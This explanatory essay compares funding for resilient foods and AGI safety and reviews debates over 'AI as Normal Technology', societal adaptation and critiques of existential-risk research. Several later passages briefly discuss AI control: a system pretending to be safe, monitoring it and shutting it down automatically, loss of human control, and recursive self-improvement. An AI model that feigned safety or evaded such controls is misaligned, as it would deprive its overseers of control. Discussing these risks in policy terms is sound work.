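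Denkenberger and colleagues warn that the percentages cover only the uncertainty inside the model. Their overall confidence is much lower because the distant future is so hard to predict. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that researches resilient foods, summarizes the study more boldly, reporting "a confidence of at least 84%" and saying that resilient foods should be a top priority.

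### How easily the result reverses

To test the result, Denkenberger and colleagues moved the most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AGI safety came out ahead. This took five inputs in Sandberg's version and three in the survey-based one: a yearly chance of nuclear war of only 0.0048%, almost no long-term harm from a 10% fall in food production, and preparation that averted only 3% of the loss from nuclear war.

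The test offers limited reassurance because it covered only the next dollar, where food's lead is largest, and changed none of the AGI inputs. If the AI risk were 10%, as Ord thinks, and doubling the research averted 10% of bad outcomes, the top of the study's range, AGI safety would be worth about six times as much. That would eliminate food's lead for the 100 millionth dollar in both versions.

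Ord's figures for nuclear war matter even more. He puts the chance of a full-scale war at 5% per century (roughly 0.05% a year) and the chance of permanent ruin if one happens at 2%. The table below shows roughly how the results change when these numbers and his 10% for AI replace the ones in Sandberg's version.

| Good done by food relative to AGI safety | Sandberg's inputs | With Ord's figures |
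|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 100 times | 2 times |
| The average dollar | 10 times | 0.2 times |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 4 times | 0.09 times |

With Ord's figures, spending a small amount on resilient foods would still be a good buy, but most of the $100 million would do more good in AGI safety. Using his figures slightly understates the value of resilient foods, because his 2% leaves out a war that made the future worse without ruining it. But anyone who accepts Ord's ranking of nuclear war and AI has little reason to accept the study's conclusion about the whole programme.

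### Loss of electricity and industry

A companion study, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), compared AGI safety with preparation for a different kind of disaster, in which the power supply and the industries that depend on it shut down and farming loses its fertiliser and fuel. The cause could be a solar storm, a cyberattack, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that disables electrical equipment, or a pandemic so severe that essential workers stay at home.

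The proposed preparation is cheap, at $30 million to $50 million for the whole programme, including testing and planning. About $5 million of that would buy a backup radio network of 10 large transmitters and 4,000 receivers, and 80% of the world's people could reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. After a disaster, the receivers could print instructions for treating water, making hand tools or converting a car so that animals could pull it.

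This study also has two versions, one based on a poll of people at a 2018 effective altruism conference and the other on Sandberg's estimates.

| Dollar spent on preparing for loss of industry | Poll-based version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 5,000 times, over 99% | 20 times, 99% |
| The average dollar | 100 times, 95% | 0.2 times, 76% |
| The last dollar | 20 times, 88% | 0.05 times, 50% |

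In Sandberg's version, the average dollar spent on preparation has a 76% chance of doing more good than a dollar spent on AGI safety, yet on average it does only a fifth as much good. This happens because the estimate for AGI safety has a much wider range. AGI safety does less good in most of the simulated cases, but in a few it does so much good that its average is higher.

The ratio is the better number for a donor who wants to do as much good as possible on average. Denkenberger and colleagues consider the percentages more reliable, because a few extreme cases can change the ratio greatly. But in work on existential risk, much of the expected value may come from those cases, and the percentages don't reflect how much good is at stake in them.

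In the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues say that AGI safety is more important overall and should get more money in total. *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics*, a notice from ACEP, Denkenberger's research centre at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, repeats this. It adds that preparing for electricity failures would generally be more cost-effective for now because so few people work on it.

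These claims are consistent because one is about the total budget and the other is about the next dollar. In the survey-based version of the food study, the 100 millionth dollar for food does six times as much good as an extra dollar for AGI safety. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would do equal good in either field once spending on food reached about $600 million. By then, AGI safety would have received $3 billion, five times as much.

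In Sandberg's version of the industry study, a more extreme case, the next dollar for preparation does 20 times as much good as the next dollar for AGI safety. But preparation has received less than $100,000 so far, and its advantage would disappear once spending reached about $2 million. A donor could therefore be 99% confident that the next dollar should go to preparation and still want AGI safety to get more than a thousand times as much money in total.

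A forum reader objected to an early draft's claim "with 99%-100% confidence" that preparation was more cost-effective, and called such confidence crazy if the authors really meant it. One of the authors replied that it would be better to describe the figure as the model's result.

### What the reviewers thought

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes expert reviews of research, chose the food study for its first evaluation. David Reinstein (2023) introduced the three reviewers in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave the study an overall score of 40 out of 100. Anca Hanea, who specialises in expert judgement and probability, gave it 80, and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave it 65.

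*Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"* (Bates, 2023) was the harshest review. Bates thought the question extremely important but found it "premature" to move money from AI safety to food because of this study alone. One objection was to using AI safety as the benchmark. A mediocre case for food could look excellent beside a very poor case for AI safety, so Bates wanted to compare both with doing nothing.

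Denkenberger and colleagues answered in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023) by comparing resilient foods with a different standard, the last and least effective dollar that Open Philanthropy expected to spend. At that dollar's cost-effectiveness, removing all existential risk would cost the equivalent of $200 trillion. They calculated that resilient foods were about 10,000 times as cost-effective. Even the low end of their range for AGI safety is about four times as cost-effective as this standard, so the study doesn't seem to have favored resilient foods by underestimating AGI safety. But a 10,000-fold gap is large enough to suggest an error, most likely in the estimate for resilient foods.

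Bates found the estimated cost especially hard to believe. The study seemed to assume that less than $100 million of research would avert a large share of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. It included nothing for raw materials and assumed that food distribution would survive the war. The authors conceded that their estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They said it covered only spending before the disaster, and argued that resilient foods would save people money afterward because stored food would become so expensive. If preparation cost ten times as much for the same benefit, the advantage of resilient foods for the average dollar would fall from 20 times to 2 times in the survey-based version and disappear in Sandberg's.

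Bates questioned the assumption of logarithmic returns, suggesting that a food might be worth nothing until researchers had finished developing it, in which case the first dollars would achieve very little. The authors replied that some early steps, such as working out which foods to prioritise, are cheap and make success more likely. That is plausible for planning but less so for a pilot factory. The 98% and 99% figures for the next dollar depend heavily on this assumption, and the authors didn't test any other.

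Bates also asked why private companies would not develop these foods anyway, if they would be cheap enough for poor people to buy in a crisis. The study did not discount future costs or benefits, and its authors agreed that discounting was an important question for later work.

### The survey and the authors' interests

The survey is the weakest evidence in the food study. ALLFED sent it to 32 researchers and got eight replies. Four of the eight respondents were affiliated with ALLFED, and two of the eight had co-written the study. ALLFED asked how much preparation would reduce the harm from a catastrophe, which may have encouraged people to assume that it would help. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that these problems probably make resilient foods look better than they are. Bates wanted them to repeat the calculation without the answers from ALLFED affiliates, but the study does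 not include this test.

Sandberg's version is a useful check because its estimates of harm are much lower, and food still ranks higher. But Bates pointed out that it amounts to a survey of one person, who is also an author. The authors replied that Sandberg had not seen the inputs to the survey-based version.

Three of the four authors have links to ALLFED, which could gain from more funding for resilient foods. In *Evaluation 3* of the paper, Janzwood (2023) thought such self-advocacy was common and partly unavoidable, since the people who study a subject closely are usually the ones who care about it. Janzwood, who disclosed being a friend and former colleague of Sandberg, worried more that policymakers would mistake a figure like 84% for an experimental result, and suggested a phrase such as "high confidence" instead.

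Hanea (2023), in *Evaluation 2*, asked whether the calculations for food and AGI were independent. The authors agreed that they were not. For example, a nuclear war could destroy the factories that make AI chips, and AI in military command systems could change the chance of war. They left these links out because modelling them properly would have required a much longer paper.

The authors also said they had never meant to take money away from AGI safety. They compared resilient foods with AGI safety because many people consider AGI the greatest existential risk, and they wanted to show that resilient foods deserved investment too.

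### What had changed by 2026

Spending on AI safety has grown since the study, which put it at about $10 million a year. 80,000 Hours now estimates about $1 billion a year for alignment and control alone. At that rate, the field would pass the study's $3 billion in three years. About 1,000 people now work on alignment and control, twice as many as the study projected by the time of dangerous AGI. If everything else stayed the same, the larger workforce would halve the value of an extra researcher and double resilient foods' lead over AI safety.

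More money also reduces the need to choose between the two. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) cites an estimate that philanthropists could soon have $37 billion to $100 billion a year to spend across all causes. The $100 million for resilient foods would be less than 0.3% of the lower annual figure.

AGI also seems likely to arrive sooner, which weakens the case for resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that preparation stops being useful once AGI exists, because AGI would either destroy humanity or provide much better ways to survive a food crisis. In Sandberg's version, if AGI arrives in about a decade, preparation stays useful for 10 years instead of 75. Its value then falls to about a sixth, and the 100 millionth dollar spent on it does less good than a dollar for AGI safety. In the survey-based version, which starts with 20 years, the value only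 halves. An early AGI would also cut short the careers that AGI safety money is assumed to fund, so AI projects that take decades would lose value too.

Nuclear risk has probably risen, which strengthens the case for resilient foods. Both RAND and Ord judged in 2024 that it had been rising. The study's method cannot show a rise, because it lowers the estimate after every year without a nuclear war. Four more such years would reduce Sandberg's starting figure from 0.70% a year to 0.68%. Doubling the yearly chance of nuclear war would almost double the value of resilient foods in Sandberg's version, but would add only about 40% in the survey-based version, where smaller food crises account for more of the benefit.

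There is still little evidence about how well preparation would work. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) describes some methods as proven, including greenhouses, seaweed and moving crops to warmer places, but lists trials of rapid deployment among the research still to do. Such trials would help test the study's assumptions about cost and effectiveness.

In Sandberg's version, the larger changes nearly cancel out. Doubling both the AI safety field and the nuclear risk would raise resilient foods' lead over AI safety for the 100 millionth dollar from 4 times to about 16, and a 10-year limit would then reduce it to about 3. The authors now expect a higher cost, which could eliminate the remaining lead.

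## Building resilience to AI instead of restricting it

Resilient foods would help people survive a disaster that nobody had prevented. Some researchers similarly propose assuming that powerful AI systems will spread and preparing society for accidents and attacks, instead of trying to control who builds the systems. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an influential case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

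"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to compare AI with electricity and the internet, not to call it unimportant. Those technologies changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them. The paper leaves out military AI, so its argument does not cover the false warnings and misplaced trust that RAND thought could lead to nuclear war.

### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI into stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws gradually change to make good use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

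Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that was unavailable when the tool was most needed. Learning from experience is also slower in the real world. The AI system AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because practice on public roads can kill people.

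Popular products can also have small effects at first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours.

### Why they distrust probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates like Ord's as a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. An AI catastrophe has no similar record or precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their answers can differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are just as uncertain. A licensing system might prevent a disaster, or make one worse by leaving everyone dependent on a few companies.

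They also argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop a model restricts freedom in a way that paying for better defences does not. They prefer policies that people with different values can accept, and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

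Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

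Scott Alexander disputes this distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Alexander argues that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if a risk were zero. He points out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, with the middle half of Metaculus estimates for one before 2050 running from 16% to 40%. He also recalls that in early March 2020, some people thought a severe Covid-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about.

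Alexander is right that the two hazards differ only in degree, since the estimates for nuclear war that RAND reviewed also vary enormously. But this does not make the AI estimates more reliable, so governments still have reason to prefer policies that work under many assumptions.

### Why they oppose limits on who can build AI

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term *nonproliferation* for policies that limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls on computer chips, licences for developers, and bans on *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run.

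Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that limits on access to dangerous AI capabilities can last. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, governments would need more and more control over research and publishing. They compare this with American restrictions on encryption software, which the government eventually dropped. Encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping.

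A single theft or leak could also defeat a policy that depends on keeping models secret. Limiting the number of developers can leave thousands of products relying on the same model, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can then exploit them all, much as computer worms once spread through machines running Microsoft Windows.

They also doubt that developers can make a model refuse every harmful request. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or trying to steal a password. Email filters, browser warnings and limits on what each employee can access may stop the theft whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Someone who learned from AI how to make a pathogen would still need materials and equipment. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA could catch that person, or someone who had learned from a textbook.

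### The resilience policies they propose

The essay groups resilience policies into four kinds.

| Kind of policy | Example | Would it help against other hazards? |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protect the free press | Yes, against many political and economic shocks |
| Building the knowledge and institutions that defences need | Hire more technical experts in government | Partly, if they also work on other technologies |
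| Defences that help however AI develops | Encourage software developers to find and fix flaws with AI | Often, since repaired software also resists attacks that do not use AI |
| Spreading AI and control over it more widely | Encourage open-weight models | Mostly no |

Narayanan and Kapoor describe all but the last kind of policy as "no regret", because they would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. This claim is narrower than the case for general resilience. A free press and well-tested software would still be useful after a volcanic eruption, but they would not provide food. The policies overlap most with preparation for cyberattacks and pandemics.

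Narayanan and Kapoor admit that spreading AI more widely could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend doing so cautiously, while preparing to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so the recommendation depends on a judgement that uncontrollable AI is unlikely or far off, for which they give no numerical estimate.

### Adaptation as a complement to restrictions

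*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends many of the same defences without rejecting restrictions on developers. It defines *adaptation* as reducing the harm expected from AI, taking as given what AI can do and who has it. It compares this with adapting to climate change, which reduces the damage from warming but does not replace cuts in emissions.

They argue, in part, that restrictions will become harder to enforce as costs fall. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3.

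Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a system, other people gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on developers act on the first two steps. Adaptation can act on any of the last three, by avoiding dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its effects.

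One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid or another essential system:

- *Avoid:* countries agree to track and prosecute attackers, and grid operators watch for intruders so that they can remove them before an attack.
- *Defend:* operators use AI to find and repair flaws in their software, and share warnings with one another.
- *Remedy:* hospitals keep backup power, cities rehearse restarting the grid, and compensation schemes spread the cost.

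Backup power and a rehearsed restart would be just as useful after a solar storm, but prosecuting terrorists would not.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not estimate how well they would work. They also want companies to release new systems in stages, starting with a few users, so that everyone else has more time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a mild version of this, saying that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. The two proposals therefore differ mainly on how much restriction is worthwhile.

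### Would the defences be ready in time?

Slow economic change does not protect anyone from an attacker, who can use a new model without waiting for companies to reorganise. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted much of the case for slow economic change, then raised the problem of misuse. He thought AI's unexpected abilities made it abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action.

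Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and had never relied on slow adoption. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been better than people at finding many software flaws. Defenders have benefited because they can test their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders can, then fix what they find. But the change was not smooth, and in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds were able to shut down major shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

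The same obstacles that slow the spread of AI could slow these defences. A hospital that takes years to adopt a new tool may take just as long to secure its network. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires new laws, public money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government is bad at all of these. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate supported, such as transparency and audits. They want to fix the normal process of government instead of bypassing it, but AI may improve several times before that is done.

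A short restriction could still be valuable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company develops a model that is much better at finding software flaws. Attackers get a similar model two months later, but hospitals need 12 months to protect themselves.

| Policy | Attackers gain access | Hospitals are ready | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Month 2 | Month 12 | 10 months |
| Delay attackers by four months | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
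| Help hospitals prepare twice as fast | Month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months |
| Do both | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |

In this case neither policy is enough by itself. A few months of restriction helps most when defenders use the time, which supports Bernardi and colleagues' view that the approaches are complementary.

Faster AI progress would make resilience harder to build. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI could create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage could be permanent. Society took decades to act against smoking, for example, even after its dangers were well known.

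Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious users. In his view, the most important users will be AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the boldest of them will determine how quickly AI is adopted. AI companies can use their latest models immediately to develop better ones. If this led to *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable one, dangerous systems could appear before AI had changed most of the economy.

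Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people can have access to AI without changing how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Alexander had cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, but the guide cited another survey in which only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

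These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and such numbers can change quickly. The guide reports that use of the reasoning models rose sharply when OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing them automatically. The reply is also more relevant to the economy than to safety, because a dangerous system inside one company would not need millions of users to cause harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system cannot overcome real-world obstacles just by improving its own design, because it would still need things such as data from experiments and permission to act. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

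### Would resilience help if people lost control?

Alexander thinks ordinary security measures would fail against a superintelligence, as Baum thought most preparations would. A good password stops most criminals, but not a determined national intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies therefore also try to make sure their own staff are loyal. Alexander wants developers to do the equivalent with AI by solving alignment. He agrees that other controls are valuable for gaining time while systems are close to human ability.

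Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI systems from gaining that much power. They would give a system only the access its task requires, monitor it, and have it shut down automatically if it crosses a safety limit. They would also require it to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone used it for important ones. A system might only pretend to be safe, but they treat this as an engineering problem, since developers can examine its internal workings and use other AI to detect deception.

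Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence rests partly on a prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level, since the best forecasters have repeatedly surpassed earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people improve because their tools improve, and that AI is one of those tools. This makes the prediction hard to test, because even if an AI beat unaided forecasters, people using AI might still do just as well.

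Bernardi and colleagues' own example of losing control shows where adaptation stops working. They imagine institutions handing more and more decisions to AI because doing so seems efficient, until people can no longer supervise the AI. One of their remedies is for government agencies to remove harmful AI systems from important roles, much as competition authorities act against companies, but that works only while the agencies can still enforce their orders. Requiring evidence that an AI system is trustworthy before it takes over high-stakes decisions looks more promising, because it applies while people are still in charge.

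*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published in Asterisk, sets out what the two camps agree on. Both say that alignment is unsolved and should not be the only defence, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that developers should face independent audits. They also agree that the "normal" view would have failed if *strong AGI*, meaning AGI that also works faster and more cheaply than people, were developed and used within a decade. The *AI 2027* camp thought this more likely than not, and expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

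Much of the disagreement about priorities is therefore about when strong AGI will arrive. If it is decades away, governments can learn from smaller failures and improve their defences. If it is a few years away, resilience work could still limit cyberattacks and pandemics, but preventing a loss of control would depend much more on alignment and on how developers build and test their systems.

### The evidence from 2026

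The American economy still looked fairly normal in the spring of 2026. As Narayanan and Kapoor report, Thompson found that growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan still expected AI's main effects to take decades.

Change was much faster inside AI companies. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the leading American laboratories had begun automating large parts of their research and engineering by early 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI report on how coding agents were changing its researchers' daily work. Alexander predicted this kind of rapid change for skilled users who face few regulations. It weakens any argument that slow adoption elsewhere will hold back AI research, though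 it does not show that AI can improve itself without limit.

The ordinary economic figures support the forecast of slow diffusion, but they are poor evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast. In 2025, both camps expected the world of early 2029 to look much like 2025, with most people still in work, so both expected a fairly normal economy in 2026. Governments would learn more about whether resilience will be enough from faster AI research, or from attacks that outpaced defences.

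Narayanan and Kapoor now plan to study some of this evidence themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. The lab will study how fast AI is spreading and the prospects of recursive self-improvement, which the original essay discussed only briefly. They still call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central, with alignment as one part of a broader set of protections.

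## Critics who say the field gives AI too much weight

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the existential-risk field about what AI will do. Other critics say that the field's values and methods lead it to rank AI higher before anyone looks at the evidence. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make the best-known case in *Democratising Risk* (2021). At the time, Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Ord also worked, and Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cremer and Kemp both described themselves as longtermists and wanted research on existential risk to continue.

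### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp use the name *techno-utopian approach* for a cluster of ideas that they trace to Bostrom's early papers. It combines three beliefs:

- *Transhumanism* holds that it would be valuable for people to use technology to become "posthuman" beings with longer and richer lives.
- *Total utilitarianism* holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being in total, so creating more happy people makes the world better.
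- *Strong longtermism* holds that, in at least some situations, people should choose whatever they expect to have the best effect on the very distant future.

Someone who holds all three views will see a technologically advanced future full of happy beings as enormously valuable, and its loss as the worst thing that could happen. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

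Ord's definition refers to humanity's potential instead of technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp think he still understands that potential in a techno-utopian way, because the last chapter of *The Precipice* focuses so much on expansion into space. They accept that individual authors hold different parts of the techno-utopian approach. Some pre-publication reviewers of their paper denied that the approach existed or that it dominated the field.

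### How it could push AI up the list

Researchers looking for threats that could kill everyone have to explain how each one would do it. Decades of measurements limit the scenarios they can propose for climate change, but there is much less evidence to rule out a scenario in which a future AI system kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp think this is one reason researchers rank AI above hazards they know more about. They warn that a field looking for the one hazard that could kill everybody "will end up writing science fiction". Ord himself described the case for AI risk as the most speculative one for any major risk in his book.

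These critics also object to the distinction between direct risks, such as AI, and the indirect ones that Ord calls risk factors. They argue that the path from AI to extinction also has many steps, and that nobody understands society well enough to say which hazards act directly. Researchers often treat AI as a single hazard even though it covers many different routes to disaster. If they searched as hard for routes from climate change to disaster, its estimated risk might rise.

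Cremer and Kemp think the same beliefs affect which remedies researchers propose. Ord recommended research on aligned AI, although he recognised that delaying or halting development could also reduce the risk. Researchers who study biological risks are more willing to propose stopping dangerous work. Cremer and Kemp suspect this is because advanced AI, unlike experiments that make viruses more dangerous, is central to the techno-utopian future. They reject the idea that powerful technologies are inevitable, citing a 1976 treaty that seems to have curtailed research on using the weather as a weapon.

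A reader could accept the critics' whole complaint, rank AI lower than Ord does, and still want much stricter limits on AI than he proposed, because the critics do not claim that AI is safe.

### The call for democratic choice

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the science of catastrophe from its ethics. People who disagree about whether a future without advanced technology would be a tragedy could then still use the same estimate of how likely a pandemic is to kill everyone.

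Cremer and Kemp also want ordinary citizens to help decide which risks to take, through surveys and assemblies that discuss policies before anyone adopts them. They argue that groups with varied ways of thinking make fewer mistakes, and that voters could block dangerous remedies. The threat of nuclear war, for example, led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. A threat of extinction could help would-be autocrats justify even more extreme powers. A later version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) adds that the field's approach suits elites who are themselves contributing to the danger.

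Democratic choice might not lower AI's ranking, however. Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and mention complaints that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. An assembly equally cautious about AI might demand tighter limits than researchers do. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys showed that small changes in wording can greatly alter people's answers about extinction, which is a good reason to prefer long discussions to quick polls.

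### Replies from the field

Cremer introduced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The post reported that senior scholars had privately warned the authors that they could lose funding over such criticism. Will MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* is among those the paper calls techno-utopian, replied that he was sorry to hear this and would like to fund more criticism. Another commenter said that whoever gave the warning had not spoken for Open Philanthropy. These replies addressed how the field treats its critics, but not whether it gives AI too much weight.

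Another commenter in the forum discussion said the paper covered too much and ignored obvious counterarguments, such as the case for *differential technological development*, which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Someone else doubted that the United States, China and Russia would all give up the advantages of new technology without the kind of global governance that Cremer and Kemp distrust. Cremer replied that the paper was meant to list open questions, and that there was little peer-reviewed evidence for differential development. But the case for bans and moratoriums also needs evidence, and a treaty on weather weapons is weak evidence that countries could agree to stop AI, which promises far larger profits and military advantages.

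Several people also accused the paper of misreading Bostrom. It criticises an essay in which he considers constant surveillance of everyone as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation. His defenders said he proposed this only for a hypothetical world in which such technologies made disaster very likely, and that he described the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and that its effect on readers mattered more than his intentions.

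A more important reply is that AI can rank highly without techno-utopian values. One reader of the paper imagined someone who wants 8 billion ordinary people to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and who gives future generations 1% of the weight of people alive today. If each person lives 80 years, that future contains 10 trillion lives, which at 1% each count for as much as 100 billion people today, or about 12 times the present population. This person would still have a strong reason to prevent extinction.

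*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) rejects the techno-utopian case for building AI quickly and argues that the existential risk from AI is too high to justify rapid development. It calls for slow, careful work that cuts existential risk to a negligible level, such as below 0.001% per century. This position is much closer to the caution Cremer and Kemp ask for than to the technological determinism they criticise.

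These examples weaken the claim that AI's rank depends on unusual values, but they don't answer the objection about evidence. Someone with ordinary values still needs to know how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some of the evidence that was missing in 2021 now exists. Developers have built general-purpose AI agents, and the tests that 80,000 Hours cites give some evidence of dangerous behaviour and abilities. Support for the last steps, from a misbehaving system to extinction or a permanent loss of control, still comes mostly from argument.

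### How much of the research is about AI

Jehn and colleagues, including Kemp, measured how much attention the field gives to each topic. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free database of academic publications, and found 3,437 documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". Many used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, such as a threat to one patient or one industry.

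The researchers sorted the documents by *bibliographic coupling*, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same sources. A shared source counted for less if many other documents cited it, so two papers did not look closely related just because both cited Bostrom. A program then grouped similar documents into clusters. The team read titles and abstracts, named the clusters, and removed those that a majority of the researchers judged irrelevant. They based the review on 1,105 documents and described ten main clusters. About half the search results had no links to the main group, so the researchers looked through those by hand for anything important.

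AI usually accounts for around a quarter of the field's publications each year, and nearly all the other clusters also discuss it. Climate change is a close second. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and ecosystem collapse hardly appears. Jehn and colleagues found no documents that explicitly examined conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk, although 80,000 Hours ranks such conflict fourth among the world's problems. They contrast the field's interests with those reflected in the United Nations' digital library, where a study found that 69% of the mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war.

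Jehn and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to older fields publishing elsewhere. Scientists had studied nuclear war for decades before anyone coined "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and most still don't use either term. Ecologists also had their own established field. Concern about AI, by contrast, developed alongside the new terms. Jehn and colleagues say Bostrom's 2002 paper mentioned AI only in passing, but AI was already high on its list of extinction risks, so they understate AI's early role.

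Jehn and colleagues want more work on other hazards and closer links with the people who already study them, but they say explicitly that they are not asking for less research on AI. Open Philanthropy, which also funded much of the work on AI risk, paid for the review. That is some evidence that a critic of the field could still get money from its largest funder, though the review is much milder than the 2021 paper.

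### Can a count of papers show that priorities are wrong?

The count measures how often researchers use two specific terms, which is a poor guide to how much work they do. It leaves out most research on nuclear war. Even a paper by Jehn on growing seaweed after a nuclear war is left out, because it uses neither term. The count also misses much of the technical research on AI safety, which appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum instead of in journals. The first omission makes AI's share of the research look too large and the second makes it look too small, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

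The right share of papers for AI also depends on the size of the risk. A quarter would roughly match AI's share of the risk in the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts, but would be low by Ord's estimates. Research shouldn't always be proportional to risk, either. A small hazard may need many studies because scientists understand it poorly, and a large one may need diplomacy more than further research.

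By December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million to other projects on global catastrophic risks. AI received 59% of the total, although some of that money went to risks that were not existential. These figures show that one important donor favoured AI, but not that the world spends too much on AI safety, because governments spend far more on pandemics and climate change.

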